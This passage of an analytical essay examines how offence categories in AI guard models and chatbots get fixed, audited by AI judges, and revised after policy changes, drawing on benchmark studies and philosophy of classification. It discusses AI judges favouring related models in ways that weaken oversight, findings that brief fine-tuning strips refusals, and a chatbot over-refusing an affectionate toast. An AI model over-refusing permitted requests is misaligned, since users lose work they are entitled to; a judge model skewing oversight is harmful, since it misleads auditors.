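Later developers can overrule a label as well as inherit it. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), developers of a guard model examined cases that were labeled harmful in public benchmarks but that their model classified as safe. They concluded that the benchmark label was wrong in 77% of these cases, including some examples of "benign demographic humor". But the developers had an interest in the result, and informed people disagree about whether a joke about a social group is benign.

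### AI judges and their relatives

Developers increasingly leave the grading to AI as well. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes how S-Eval uses one model to generate more than 220,000 test prompts and another to score the answers, without human annotation. An audit this large would be impractical for people, but its results depend on the model that does the scoring.

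*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compares two AI judges' ratings of a model's responses before and after safety training. By LlamaGuard's ratings, 252 responses changed from unsafe to safe. The second judge rated 246 of the new responses safe, but it rated the original response safe too in 100 of those cases, leaving 146 confirmed changes. The corrected model looks safe by either judge's ratings, but the ratings differ on how much the training improved it. The test covered harmful requests in general, and results might differ for offensive language.

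Adding a second judge helps less if the two judges are related. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts. They trained smaller student models on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against one another.

The measure of favouritism compares how often a judge picked its own student with how often another judge picked the same student. If GPT-4o picked its student in 60% of comparisons and Gemini picked that student in 40%, the average would be 50%, and GPT-4o's figure would be 20% above it. The final score averages this excess over both judges. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 24% with one type of student and 28% with another. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, so judges don't always favour their own students.

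The preference could also pass through an intermediate model. When the researchers used a student's answers to train a new student, the original judge still favoured the new student, with a score of about 20%. The judges generally could not recognise their own students' writing, so asking a judge whether it is related to a model would not solve the problem.

Li, Sun and colleagues found that judges favoured their student models more on subjective questions, and on subjective criteria such as fairness, than on questions with a definite answer. Favouritism may therefore be a problem for contested categories, but their experiment did not test any. Much of what passed from judge to student was style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the favouritism score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9%. A judge might therefore favour its student's writing style without having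 passed on its view of a contested category such as reclaimed slurs.

Even models from unrelated developers may not be independent judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges favour models that make similar mistakes to their own, and that models' mistakes have become more alike as their capabilities have increased. If several leading models misread the toast in the same way, an auditor who consulted all of them might take their agreement as confirmation.

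### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that people and language models could reinforce one another's beliefs until those beliefs become very hard to change. They use "lock-in" broadly to mean that some ideas become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. In their mathematics, they use it more narrowly to mean that a population confidently believes something false.

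Their model has one AI and *N* − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person repeatedly takes a measurement with some random error. At every step the AI combines the people's current beliefs and tells them the result. The people treat this result as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice.

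Suppose the AI gives each person's belief a weight of *a*, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of *b*. If every person holds one unit of confidence, the AI gains (*N* − 1) × *a* units from them, and each person then gets back *b* times that amount. One round trip therefore multiplies the old confidence by

(*N* − 1) × *a* × *b*

If this number is below 1, the repeated evidence fades and new measurements lead the group to the truth. If it is above 1, the repeated evidence grows exponentially while evidence from new measurements accumulates at a steady rate, so the random errors in the early measurements are never corrected. With 100 people and weights of 0.1, the number is exactly 1, and slightly more trust would cause lock-in.

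Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, so a large population does not guarantee lock-in. The result shows only that the group will not settle on the exact truth, so the error could be small.

They then simulated the process with 100 AI agents, each playing a person with an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the late US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. The agents consulted an AI "authority" that had learned its views from them. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the range. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language. But the researchers told the agents how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, and people may be more stubborn than the agents were.

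The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one.

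Something else could have changed on those dates, so the researchers also followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who they were. All six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two falls were statistically significant, and neither was in the main measure. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. A narrower range of topics is also weak evidence of narrower beliefs, since people may just have learned what the chatbot was useful for.

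The narrow sense of lock-in does not fit contested categories well. The people in the model are all measuring one number that has a true value, but there is no measurement that all sides would accept for whether the toast is an identity attack, so a chatbot that refuses to write the toast has not necessarily locked in a falsehood. The mathematics better fits factual questions around the dispute, such as how many gay men would object to the toast.

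Double counting does carry over. Suppose three classifiers flag the toast, each is right 80% of the time, and an auditor starts with no view either way. If the classifiers are independent, their agreement raises the odds that they are right to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of 98%. If the second and third just copy the first, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%. An auditor who doesn't know where the classifiers' labels came from can't tell which figure applies. And if people dispute what "right" means, agreement among even perfectly independent classifiers would show only that they share a definition.

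The broader sense of lock-in also fits, but in Qiu and colleagues' model, lock-in happens because people change their minds. An offence category can become fixed in software while people's opinions stay the same or move the other way. Gay men could go on using the word among friends, and most annotators could come to accept it, while chatbots trained on older labels still refused to write the toast. A study of users' messages would probably miss this. Researchers would have to trace the chatbots' labels back to their source and ask people to judge the same examples again.

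## Whether the category can be changed after training

If the developer decides that the toast was harmless and exempts affectionate uses of reclaimed slurs from the content policy, the old category may still survive, depending partly on where the correction put it.

The most direct evidence comes from guard models. Many of them take a written policy along with the content they judge, so researchers can change the policy and see whether the verdict changes.

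### Changing the rule and keeping the content

In the cleanest version of this experiment, a model judges the same content under two policies that call for opposite verdicts. A model that applies the policy will change its verdict, whereas one that has only learned to recognise certain words or images will give the same verdict both times.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether three models change their verdicts when the rules change. Each example in the benchmark they used comes with a list of rules, about 14 on average. They took examples that broke a rule and deleted only the rule or rules broken, which changed the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases. A version of it that reasons in writing before answering switched in 82%, and DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, switched in only 36%.

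DynaGuard's result is surprising because its developers built it to apply user-written policies. Li, Zhao and Xiao conclude that the specialist training weakened an ability that general-purpose models keep.

However, with every rule deleted, all three models called almost everything safe, so DynaGuard had not learned to flag certain content regardless of the policy. It seems to need a list of rules before it flags anything, but which rules are in the list seems to affect its decisions less than it should.

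They also shuffled the rules on another dataset, which should not change any verdict. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, the largest drop among the four models they tested. However, its verdicts were more consistent across orders (87%) than those of plain Qwen3-4B (80%), and nearly as consistent as those of the reasoning version (89%). Both DynaGuard and the general-purpose model were therefore sensitive to the order of the rules.

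### A fixed category or a lenient model

The 64% and the 36% might also reflect a tendency to call content safe regardless of the rules. A model that ignored the rules and called 80% of all content safe would score 80%, because "safe" is always the right answer after the deletion. Counting only the examples that a model had first flagged would reduce this problem, but Li, Zhao and Xiao do not say whether they did so.

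Their other figures allow a rough check. If *e* is the share of a model's verdicts that are wrong and *F* is its F1 score, the share of all examples that it correctly flags is

*t* = *F* × *e* ÷ (2 × (1 − *F*))

and the share it flags in total is 2*t* + *e* − *p*, where *p* is the share that really is unsafe. Since *p* is the same for every model, it cancels out when comparing two of them. On the benchmark as a whole, plain Qwen3-4B flagged about 14 percentage points fewer examples than DynaGuard-8B, and the reasoning version flagged about 13 points more.

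Leniency could therefore explain why plain Qwen3-4B beat DynaGuard. It can't explain the reasoning version's 82%, because that model was stricter than DynaGuard overall and still changed its verdict much more often. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of specialist training, since DynaGuard-8B is about twice the size of the other two models and does not reason in writing.

A better test changes the rules in both directions. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model from the Chinese company Ant Group and a test with 2,000 examples in four equal groups. Half are unsafe under the guard's default policy and half are safe, and the active policy covers half of each. The table shows how often two models flagged examples in each group, calculated from their reported accuracy. The SingGuard figures are for its slowest and most thorough setting.

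| Default verdict | Does an active rule cover it? | Flagged by Qwen3-VL-8B | Flagged by SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Yes | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Unsafe | No | 26.2% | 27.8% |
| Safe | Yes | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe | No | 5.6% | 8.4% |

The general-purpose Qwen model flags less of everything than SingGuard does. It wrongly flagged 26.2% of the second group, which the new rules permit, compared with 27.8% for SingGuard, but it also missed 62% of the content that a new rule had prohibited. An auditor who looked only at permitted content would see just the lower rate of wrong flags and think Qwen slightly more flexible.

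The gap between covered and uncovered content is more informative, because a model that ignored the rules would have no gap. The gap is 26 points for Qwen and 48 for SingGuard on content that is unsafe by default, and 32 and 49 on content that is safe by default. This comparison assumes that the groups contain similar material. If they do, specialist training made SingGuard considerably more responsive to its policy, although the default verdict still affected both models. SingGuard flagged 76% of covered content when it was unsafe by default and only 57% when it was safe by default.

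### When specialist training makes a guard rigid

SingGuard's developers trained it on the same content under different policies, recalculating the correct label each time. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took this idea further with images. Its benchmark pairs each of 265 images with an average of seven or eight policies, and nearly every image is acceptable under some and prohibited under others. For example, a policy for medical education might allow nudity that a family-safe policy would block. A model gets credit on the main score only for handling such reversals on the same image, so it can't score well by being generally strict or lenient.

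Most models did badly. Llama Guard 4, Meta's guard model, scored 1.6 out of 100. Among general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6. The companies behind these three have since released stronger models, which may do better. The researchers' own guard, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, scored 72.1. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from the model family that guard was built on, scored 4.8.

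The method behind this improvement uses matched pairs. During training, the model sees one image under a policy that blocks it and under another that permits it. The researchers add a penalty of

max(0, *m* − (score under the blocking policy − score under the permitting policy))

where each score measures how strongly the model favours the answer "unsafe", and *m* is the gap they want between the two. A model that gives the image the same score under both policies pays the full penalty *m*, whichever verdict it prefers. Training on separate examples doesn't make this comparison, so a model can reduce its errors by learning what unsafe images usually look like.

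PolicyShiftGuard was still less accurate on new kinds of policy, scoring 70% compared with 86% on the kinds used in training. People scored 90% on the new kinds and 88% on the others. The policies also depend on facts that an annotator can list, such as whether an image shows a weapon or a medical setting. Whether a man is using a slur fondly is much harder to establish, so these results probably overstate how well a similar guard would handle the toast.

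Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) report the strongest case of rigidity in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. They wrote five policies for the same 62 pairs of images, from one that allows everything to one that forbids even a kiss. They trained a model under a single policy and tested it under all five. They used two training methods, one that taught the model to reproduce the right answers and one that rewarded it for a correct verdict. The scores below are F1, except under policy 1, where they are accuracy because no image is unsafe.

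| Training | Policy 1 (most permissive) | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 (strictest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| Right answers, policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewards, policy 1 | 50 | 21 | 35 | 71 | 66 |
| Right answers, policy 5 | 41 | 19 | 41 | 73 | 84 |
| Rewards, policy 5 | 42 | 18 | 38 | 72 | 73 |

After training on the correct answers under policy 1, the model labeled every image safe, even when it was given a policy under which the image was unsafe. This is complete entrenchment, but the case is extreme because every training example had the same answer. The model could answer correctly during training without using either the image or the policy.

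Training on the strictest policy did far less damage. The score under that policy rose by 14 points, and no other score changed by more than 7. Piao and colleagues call the drops under the permissive policies severe, which seems too strong for falls from 47 to 41 and from 21 to 19. Training with rewards kept the model close to its starting point under every policy, including the one it was supposed to learn. Rewards may appear to preserve flexibility partly because the model learned less.

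A guard that its developers call adaptable may also fail another group's test. For example, the reward-trained guard by Piao and colleagues scored 4.0 in Song and colleagues' comparison, slightly below the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, provide evidence closer to offensive language. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuardMix, a dataset with one fixed list of harms, and then tested it on new policies. Training raised the model's average F1 score on these policies from 0.788 to 0.845, and to 0.878 when the training included written reasoning. Training on one list of categories evidently doesn't have to make a model worse at applying others.

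The average combines two tests, though. The first mostly adds prohibitions, such as a ban on giving tax advice. The second includes policies that can contradict the original list, such as one that allows slurs in a game. Training without reasoning barely changed the score on the second test (0.822 before, 0.818 after), so its improvement in the average came from the first test. Training with reasoning raised the second test's score to 0.882. A developer who wants to exempt the toast needs the model to set an old rule aside, which is harder to learn than enforcing an additional one.

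These experiments suggest that specialist training makes a guard rigid when it always gives the same content the same verdict. DynaGuard doesn't fit this explanation well, because it was trained on many policies. Li, Zhao and Xiao suspect that it relied on the wording and order of the rule lists in its training data. They trained their own guard on lists that almost never repeated, but it was only slightly more accurate than DynaGuard-8B (72.2% against 71.8%) on the benchmark with shuffled and deleted rules.

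### Putting the policy in the prompt

A developer can avoid some of these problems by not training the category into the guard. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two ways of enforcing a content policy. In the older one, a classifier learns from examples that annotators have labelled according to guidelines. When the guidelines change, relabelling all the old examples is often impractical, so the classifier may learn from a mixture of old and new rules. In the newer one, the developer gives the written policy to a language model, which applies it directly, so the developer can change the rule by editing the text.

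OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, works this way. It is a pair of open models that developers can run on their own computers. The developer supplies a policy and some content, and the model reasons about the policy before classifying the content. A developer who wants to exempt the toast can add the exemption to the policy and test it the same day.

The approach has drawbacks. Palla and colleagues point out that small changes in presentation, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, can change a model's verdicts. A badly written sentence in a policy can also affect every case it covers, whereas individual mistakes in a large set of labelled examples average out. Developers still need human labels to compare with the model's verdicts and check that it applies the policy as intended, although they may need fewer.

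A clear exemption may also make a guard too lenient in general, as happened with ShieldGemma. A developer who tests only the toast would think the new rule had worked.

Following an unusual policy often takes more computation than following a familiar one. Sreedhar and colleagues found that one sentence of reasoning worked as well as a long explanation on standard safety tests, but on policies that could contradict the training categories, the short version scored 0.837 and the long one 0.882. On the image benchmark by Song and colleagues, reasoning raised one small model's score from 4.4 to 17.8 but increased the time per image from less than 0.1 seconds to about 20 seconds.

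SingGuard has a setting that gives a quick verdict when the model is confident and reasons only when it isn't. It takes 0.67 seconds per example on average, compared with 0.43 for the fast setting and 7.28 for the slow one, which checks the content against each rule in turn. On changed policies, this setting is almost as accurate as the slow one (73.8% against 74.2%). But a guard could be confident because it learned the old rule in training, and would then skip the reasoning that might have corrected it.

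The order of the output matters too. SingGuard gives a first verdict before it reasons, and Bai and colleagues noticed that the reasoning could merely justify that verdict. They therefore excluded the first word from the reward-based stage of training, so that the model would be freer to revise its verdict.

### Keeping precedents that people can relabel

A written rule may be too vague to settle cases like the toast, and a trained classifier is hard to revise. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both problems by storing the policy as a library of past decisions. The system comes from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company known abroad as RedNote.

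When a new post arrives, a model extracts its main claim, topic and style, along with six to eight passages that look relevant to moderation. A second model turns this summary into a list of numbers, so that similar posts have similar numbers. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in the library. Each case has its own similarity threshold, and if the new post meets it, the case counts as one vote for the label that moderators gave it. The post gets the label with the most votes. If it meets none of the thresholds, a person decides.

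Suppose 12 precedents are similar enough to the toast to vote, with 8 labelled "attack" and 4 "allowed". The system flags the toast. After the policy changes, moderators review the precedents and relabel 5 of the 8 "attack" precedents as "allowed" because they are affectionate uses. The vote is now 9 to 3 for "allowed", and nobody has retrained a model. Each precedent also has a recorded reason, so moderators can look up why a past decision was made, which most training labels do not allow.

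Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then added four exemptions, including one for people who are sad about a breakup or frustrated at not finding a partner. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table gives averages across the four levels. Precision measures what share of the posts given a label deserved it, and recall measures what share of the posts deserving a label received it.

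| System | Precision before | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 83.9% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 76.6% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 78.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% |

The fine-tuned model lost about 11 or 12 points. The researchers do not describe retraining it on the new labels, so the drop probably reflects what happens when a developer changes the rules without retraining the classifier.

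Class-RAG also retrieves examples from an editable library, but it passes them to a fine-tuned classifier, which makes the decision. If Lu and colleagues updated its library as they did CaseLaw's, Class-RAG's decline suggests that the old category remained in the classifier's weights and outweighed the new examples.

A general-purpose model given only the policy in its prompt did much worse than any of these, with average precision of about 50% before the change and 46% after. Its precision fell less than the fine-tuned model's, but it also started much lower.

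CaseLaw's flexibility depends on a lot of human work. With 1,000 cases in the library, its F1 score was 64.0; with 40,000, it was 83.8. When the rules change, moderators have to find the affected cases by searching for keywords and similar posts, and the votes from any cases they miss will still follow the old rule.

A change of policy also doesn't alter the model that summarises posts, which learned from 100,000 annotated examples and stays fixed afterwards. If it copies out the slur but leaves out the detail that the friends are all gay, every later step will treat the toast as an insult, and relabelling precedents can't fix that. The test may have missed this problem because every exemption made the rules looser. A new prohibition might depend on details that the summariser had never learned to keep.

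### What Meta had to change in January 2025

Real policies change much as they do in these experiments. In January 2025 Meta rewrote its rules on hateful conduct for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The new rules allow users to call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation, which the old rules prohibited. Meta argued that people should be able to say on its platforms what politicians can say in Congress. LGBTQ advocacy groups condemned the change.

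Meta's new rule permits posts that call gay people mentally ill, which the old rule prohibited. To apply the new rule consistently, Meta would have to update its guidance for human reviewers, the labels on stored examples, the classifiers trained on those labels and the tests for those classifiers.

The tests are easy to overlook when a category changes. Suppose an old test set contains 1,000 posts labelled as attacks, and the new rules permit 100 of them. A classifier that applies the new rules perfectly will appear to miss 10% of attacks. An engineer who relies on the old test may reject it and choose one that still enforces the old rules.

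Meta also announced that its automated systems would need more confidence before removing a post, and would generally act on less serious violations only after a user reported them. A company can raise a confidence threshold immediately, without training anything. But doing so doesn't move the boundary to match the new policy, because a higher threshold lets through more of every kind of insult, including those the rules still prohibit.

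As with Perspective, a new policy also doesn't change the datasets and models that other people have built on the old judgements. Meta's own Llama Guard uses a separate list of hazards, so a developer who screens a chatbot with it might block a sentence that Facebook now allows.

### Missing text and trained habits

A new policy can't reverse some corrections, because they leave the model without the knowledge it needs to follow the policy. If a pretraining filter removed pages where gay men use a slur fondly, the model may never have learned what fond use looks like. The developer can tell the model that such use is acceptable, but that doesn't teach it to recognize fond use.

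Further training may only slowly restore knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found with knowledge of biological threats. But their filtered model could use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt. A developer could likewise give a chatbot examples of affectionate use along with the new rule, although they would first have to realise that the examples were missing.

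Post-training seems easier to undo. Some studies have found that a little further training can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse, sometimes even when the new examples are harmless. This counts against the idea that a corrected category becomes permanent once it is in the weights.

But removing a habit is easier than revising it. The developer wants a chatbot that will write the toast but still decline to write a homophobic insult, and further training that weakens every refusal doesn't achieve this. Users like the man planning the party also can't retrain the model through a chat window.

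The experiments with changed policies don't show how hard such a revision would be, because they tested models that judge content, not chatbots that had learned to avoid writing it. In the earlier example, reward-based training reduced the toast from about 100 replies in every 1,000 to about two. A guard model updated with the new policy would let those two through, but it can't make the chatbot write the other 98. To recover them, the developer would have to retrain the chatbot or find an instruction strong enough to overcome its training.

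## When fixing a category in place is wrong, and when it is not

Developers want some categories to be hard to remove. Consistently refusing to write death threats, for example, is uncontroversial. Anyone who objects to entrenching the judgement about the toast therefore needs a reason that doesn't also apply to every rule a developer enforces.

### When people respond to a category

In *Kinds of People* (2006), a lecture to the British Academy, the philosopher Ian Hacking describes a "looping effect", in which people change how they behave and think of themselves in response to how experts classify them. The classification then fits them less well, so the experts revise it, and people respond to the revision.

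Hacking's first example of the effect was multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began diagnosing it in patients with two or three personalities. Clinics, training weekends and television talk shows spread the idea. Within a decade the average patient had 17 personalities, and psychiatrists treated large numbers as a standard symptom. In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never be bars for people with multiple personalities the way there are gay bars, but he visited one in 1991.

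People can also resist a classification. Hacking's "famous case" in *Making Up People*, an essay published the same year in the London Review of Books, is homosexuality. Doctors turned it into a medical condition in the late 19th century, and gay pride and the movements before it gave gay people back some control over how others classified them. Reclaimed slurs are part of that history.

In Hacking's examples, experts keep revising the classification. A classifier with fixed weights stops that revision, so it may become outdated as people change. It could also become more accurate because of its own effect on people. Suppose people on a forum post 600 abusive uses of a slur and 400 affectionate ones, and a filter removes them all. The filter is right 60% of the time. Most of the affectionate users go elsewhere, and a year later people post 450 abusive uses and 100 affectionate ones. The same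 filter is now right 82% of the time. A developer who collects new training data from the forum will conclude that the word is usually abusive.

The men who left the forum may still use the word with their friends. *Identifying the Explanatory Domain of the Looping Effect* (Vesterinen, 2021) distinguishes reactions to a label's stigma from changes in the behaviour it describes. One of Hacking's examples is that people stopped reporting auditory hallucinations once these became important in diagnosing schizophrenia. The change was mainly in what people told their doctors. Likewise, the filter's category now fits the forum's text better but fits gay men's lives no better than before, and a model trained on the forum can learn only from the text.

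The best reply to Hacking is that people's reactions to being classified don't always make the classification out of date. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, argues that they do so only when many people change in the same way, so that the criteria or the stereotype no longer fit them. A diagnosis of depression may change a patient's life without changing what counts as depression. Anyone who says that an offence category is out of date therefore has to show it for that category.

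Tsou's examples of stable classifications are mostly biological, such as Down syndrome, which doctors can define by an extra chromosome. Offence categories have no such biological marker, and they may also be hard to keep up to date. Laimann (2017) argues in *Capricious kinds* that many human classifications are troublesome more because people change in unexpected ways than because they change quickly. Laimann attributes these unexpected changes to the social status that the classification carries.

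Hacking's argument applies only indirectly to the toast, because an "identity attack" is a kind of text and Hacking was writing about kinds of people. He also denied that names have these effects by themselves, without institutions and experts. Still, looping is a good reason to recheck offence categories. Chien and Danks (2024) similarly say in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* that measures of harm may need regular recalibration as cultures shift. This is an objection to leaving a category unchanged for years, which a developer can meet by reviewing the category.

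### Noticing a group and ignoring it

Suppose a school has a pupil who speaks little English. A separate class marks the child as different, but in an ordinary class the child can't follow the lessons. The legal scholar Martha Minow calls this kind of problem "the dilemma of difference" in *Making All the Difference* (1990). Schools can stigmatise children by focusing on a difference or by ignoring it.

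The developer of the chatbot faces the same dilemma. If only gay users may have the toast, the chatbot has to ask or guess who is gay. It may offend someone by guessing wrong, and even a correct guess may expose a user who shares a computer with their family. If one strict rule covers everybody, the chatbot refuses the toast. Experiments have shown problems with both approaches. Some models refused more often when a user said he was Black, and another became less likely to recognise that a prompt was about race.

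Chien and Danks describe a case where ignoring a difference costs money. A system may associate less education with lower creditworthiness, which looks like an insult to less-educated people. If a developer removes the association, the system may approve loans for people who can't repay them without extra support.

Minow responds to the dilemma by questioning the norm that makes one group count as different. In one of Minow's cases, a deaf girl's parents wanted a sign-language interpreter in her classroom. Minow suggests teaching the whole class to sign, which would make the girl's deafness matter less without singling her out.

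For the toast, the unstated norm is how an outsider would read the slur. A developer could replace it with a rule that lets any user have the toast if the conversation shows that the word is meant fondly, so the chatbot would no longer need to guess who is gay. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because some reclaimed words are acceptable only between members of the group. A straight man who asked for the same toast might be just as fond of his friends, but some of them might still object to the word.

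### Affirming groups and undoing what produces them

In *From Redistribution to Recognition* (1995), the philosopher Nancy Fraser contrasts two ways of correcting an injustice. Affirmative remedies correct unfair outcomes but leave in place the arrangements that produce them, while transformative remedies change those arrangements. In *Equality, Identity and Social Justice*, Fraser's examples of affirmative remedies for racialised poverty in the United States are public assistance and affirmative action. A transformative remedy would change the division of labour and the conditions in which everyone lives.

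Fraser applies the same contrast to sexuality, calling gay identity politics affirmative because it seeks respect for gay people as a group, and queer politics transformative because it questions the division of people into gay and straight. In *Rethinking Recognition* (2000), Fraser is more worried about affirming identities. Campaigns over identity had by then fuelled ethnic cleansing as well as resistance to it, and Fraser warns that such campaigns can simplify groups and treat them as fixed.

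Most corrections to chatbots are affirmative in this sense. The developer adds a group to a protected list and penalises insults to its members. Somebody has to choose which groups to list, and the model learns to treat those groups as the ones that matter. If Fraser is right, a correction could reduce insults and still make the boundaries between groups look more natural than they are.

But affirming a group does not have to fix its boundaries in place. Iris Marion Young replied to Fraser that groups usually seek recognition as a means to economic and political equality. A group that wins equality may come to care less about its boundaries.

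A developer also probably can't carry out a transformative remedy by deleting a category. Prejudice against gay people would continue outside the model, and a model that couldn't recognise gay people as a group would struggle to recognise an attack on them.

*Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) offers a more promising way to use a category without endorsing it. In one example, a hiring committee finds that its applicants are unbalanced by gender, although men and women want to apply at about the same rate. The committee estimates how many people from each group would apply if it held a booth at various career fairs, then chooses the fairs that would reduce the gap most. The method treats a gender as a set of people, who need not have anything else in common. The stated purpose of the categories is to undo the circumstances that make them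 relevant when they shouldn't be.

Someone still has to put each applicant in a group. The method also needs an outcome that everyone agrees to count, such as applications. People disagree about what counts as offence, so it has no equivalent measure.

### Removing group tags from images

Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, show the dilemma in image tagging, where software attaches words to a picture. They describe four ways in which tags can harm a social group:

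- reifying it, by treating its boundaries as natural and fixed
- stereotyping it
- demeaning it
- erasing it, by failing to recognise the group or things bound up with its identity

A system that tags people in pictures as "man" or "woman" reifies gender, because it treats gender as binary and visible. The obvious correction is to remove the tags, which may also protect people whom a tag would expose to surveillance or violence.

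But without group tags, a system might label a photograph of suffragists on a march "people", "walking" and "street", which leaves out that these are women and why they are marching. The obvious correction for this erasure, adding group tags and making sure the system applies them correctly, brings back the assumption that a system can detect from an image who belongs to a group.

Other corrections can also erase a group. A developer who notices that a system tags Black and white football players differently might make it use the same tags equally often for both. Katzman and colleagues point out that this can deny the role race plays in people's lives. When the blogging site Tumblr banned "adult content", it also removed posts from queer communities.

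Katzman and colleagues argue that the right choice depends partly on how people will use the system. A social media platform's developer might remove some tags to avoid stereotyping or demeaning people, while the developer of a tool that describes images to blind people might decide that erasure is worse than some incorrect tags. This seems reasonable, because sighted users can see what the tags leave out, but blind users may have no other information about the image.

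The choice still harms people in the pictures, because the tool will place some of them in the wrong group. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, treat the people depicted and the people who receive the captions as separate stakeholders. They also warn against using blind people's needs as an easy justification. Researchers mention describing images for blind users far more often than any other application, but the captions in two popular datasets often don't meet those users' stated needs. A developer who keeps group tags for blind people's sake should check that blind people want them.

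If one model serves both the platform and the tool, retraining it to stop recognising suffragists would affect both products, whereas hiding the tag on the platform would leave it available to the tool's blind users. A category can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another, which counts against fixing it in the shared part of a system.

### Words that describe and judge

Philosophers call concepts such as courage, brutality and treachery "thick", a term from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Thick concepts describe an act and evaluate it at once. "Wrong" is a thin concept, because it condemns an act but barely describes it. "Offensive" is at least somewhat thick. Someone who calls a joke offensive usually means both that it insults or upsets people and that the speaker shouldn't have told it.

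Philosophers disagree about whether a category's description can be separated from the judgement it carries. R. M. Hare thought it could. On this view, "identity attack" might combine the description "a hostile comment aimed at someone because of their identity" with the judgement that such comments are wrong. A model could learn the description and leave the judgement to the developer, who might block these comments in a classroom and allow them in a novel. Fixing the description would then be fairly harmless, because the developer could change the policy by changing only what the system does when the description applies.

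Even if a purely descriptive boundary exists, a classifier may not learn it. The training labels record each rater's overall verdict, and the classifier may match most of the verdicts by detecting slurs. It is also hard to write the description without making value judgments. For example, garak's definition of an identity attack covers "negative" comments, and people who disagree about the toast may disagree about whether it is negative.

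Users may also mistake a description for a judgement. *Some Myths About Bias* (Calado, 2025) criticises tests that give a model a single bias score, because they don't distinguish insults from stereotypes or from a lack of information about a group. A test may find that a model associates women with motherhood, which could be a stereotype without being an insult. Researchers who assume that all bias is harmful will treat it as an attack on women. How strongly a model makes an association doesn't show how harmful it is.

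John McDowell argued that the description and the judgement often can't be separated. In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), he suggests that the things people group under an evaluative term may have nothing in common that an outsider could recognise. The outsider would have to understand what those people care about to predict which new cases they will include. If that is true of "offensive", a model that reliably distinguishes affectionate uses of slurs from hostile ones in new conversations must be tracking its raters' outlook on how people should treat one another. Training on the auditor's labels would then pass on some of the auditor's values, and adding an exemption to the policy might not remove them.

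This inference also has gaps, because a model can track an outlook without adopting it. Williams thought that an observer, such as an anthropologist, could follow how a community uses a thick concept without fully sharing its values. A capable model might learn several communities' outlooks and apply whichever one the policy specifies.

There may also be a pattern that McDowell's outsider would miss. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn moral terms from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, so the examples must have something in common. The pattern might be too complicated to write down but still learnable from very many labels. A model that found it would match the raters' labels without understanding their concerns.

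Current systems don't settle this debate. A guard model that flags every reclaimed slur may have learned neither a sound description nor anyone's outlook, since a list of words could produce the same result. The two views still suggest different priorities for a developer. If the description can be separated from the outlook, what matters most is who decides what happens to flagged text. If it can't, it matters more whose judgements supplied the labels, because a later change of policy may not undo them.

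### Four conditions for flattening

Every audit has to simplify. Mushkani counts simplification as ontological flattening only when four conditions all hold. The table applies these conditions to the correction that suppressed the toast and to an imagined guard model whose developer keeps a written policy and answers appeals.

| Condition | Correction that suppressed the toast | Guard model with a written policy and appeals |
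|---|---|---|
| The concept is disputed or depends on context | Yes, since even annotators from the communities concerned rarely agreed about slurs | Yes, for the same reason |
| The system fixes it as a restricted category or measure | Yes, as a score and a threshold | Yes, as a clause in the policy |
| The system loses disagreement, uncertainty or context | Yes, if it drops "unsure" ratings and ignores the speaker | No, if it considers the conversation and the developer keeps dissenting ratings |
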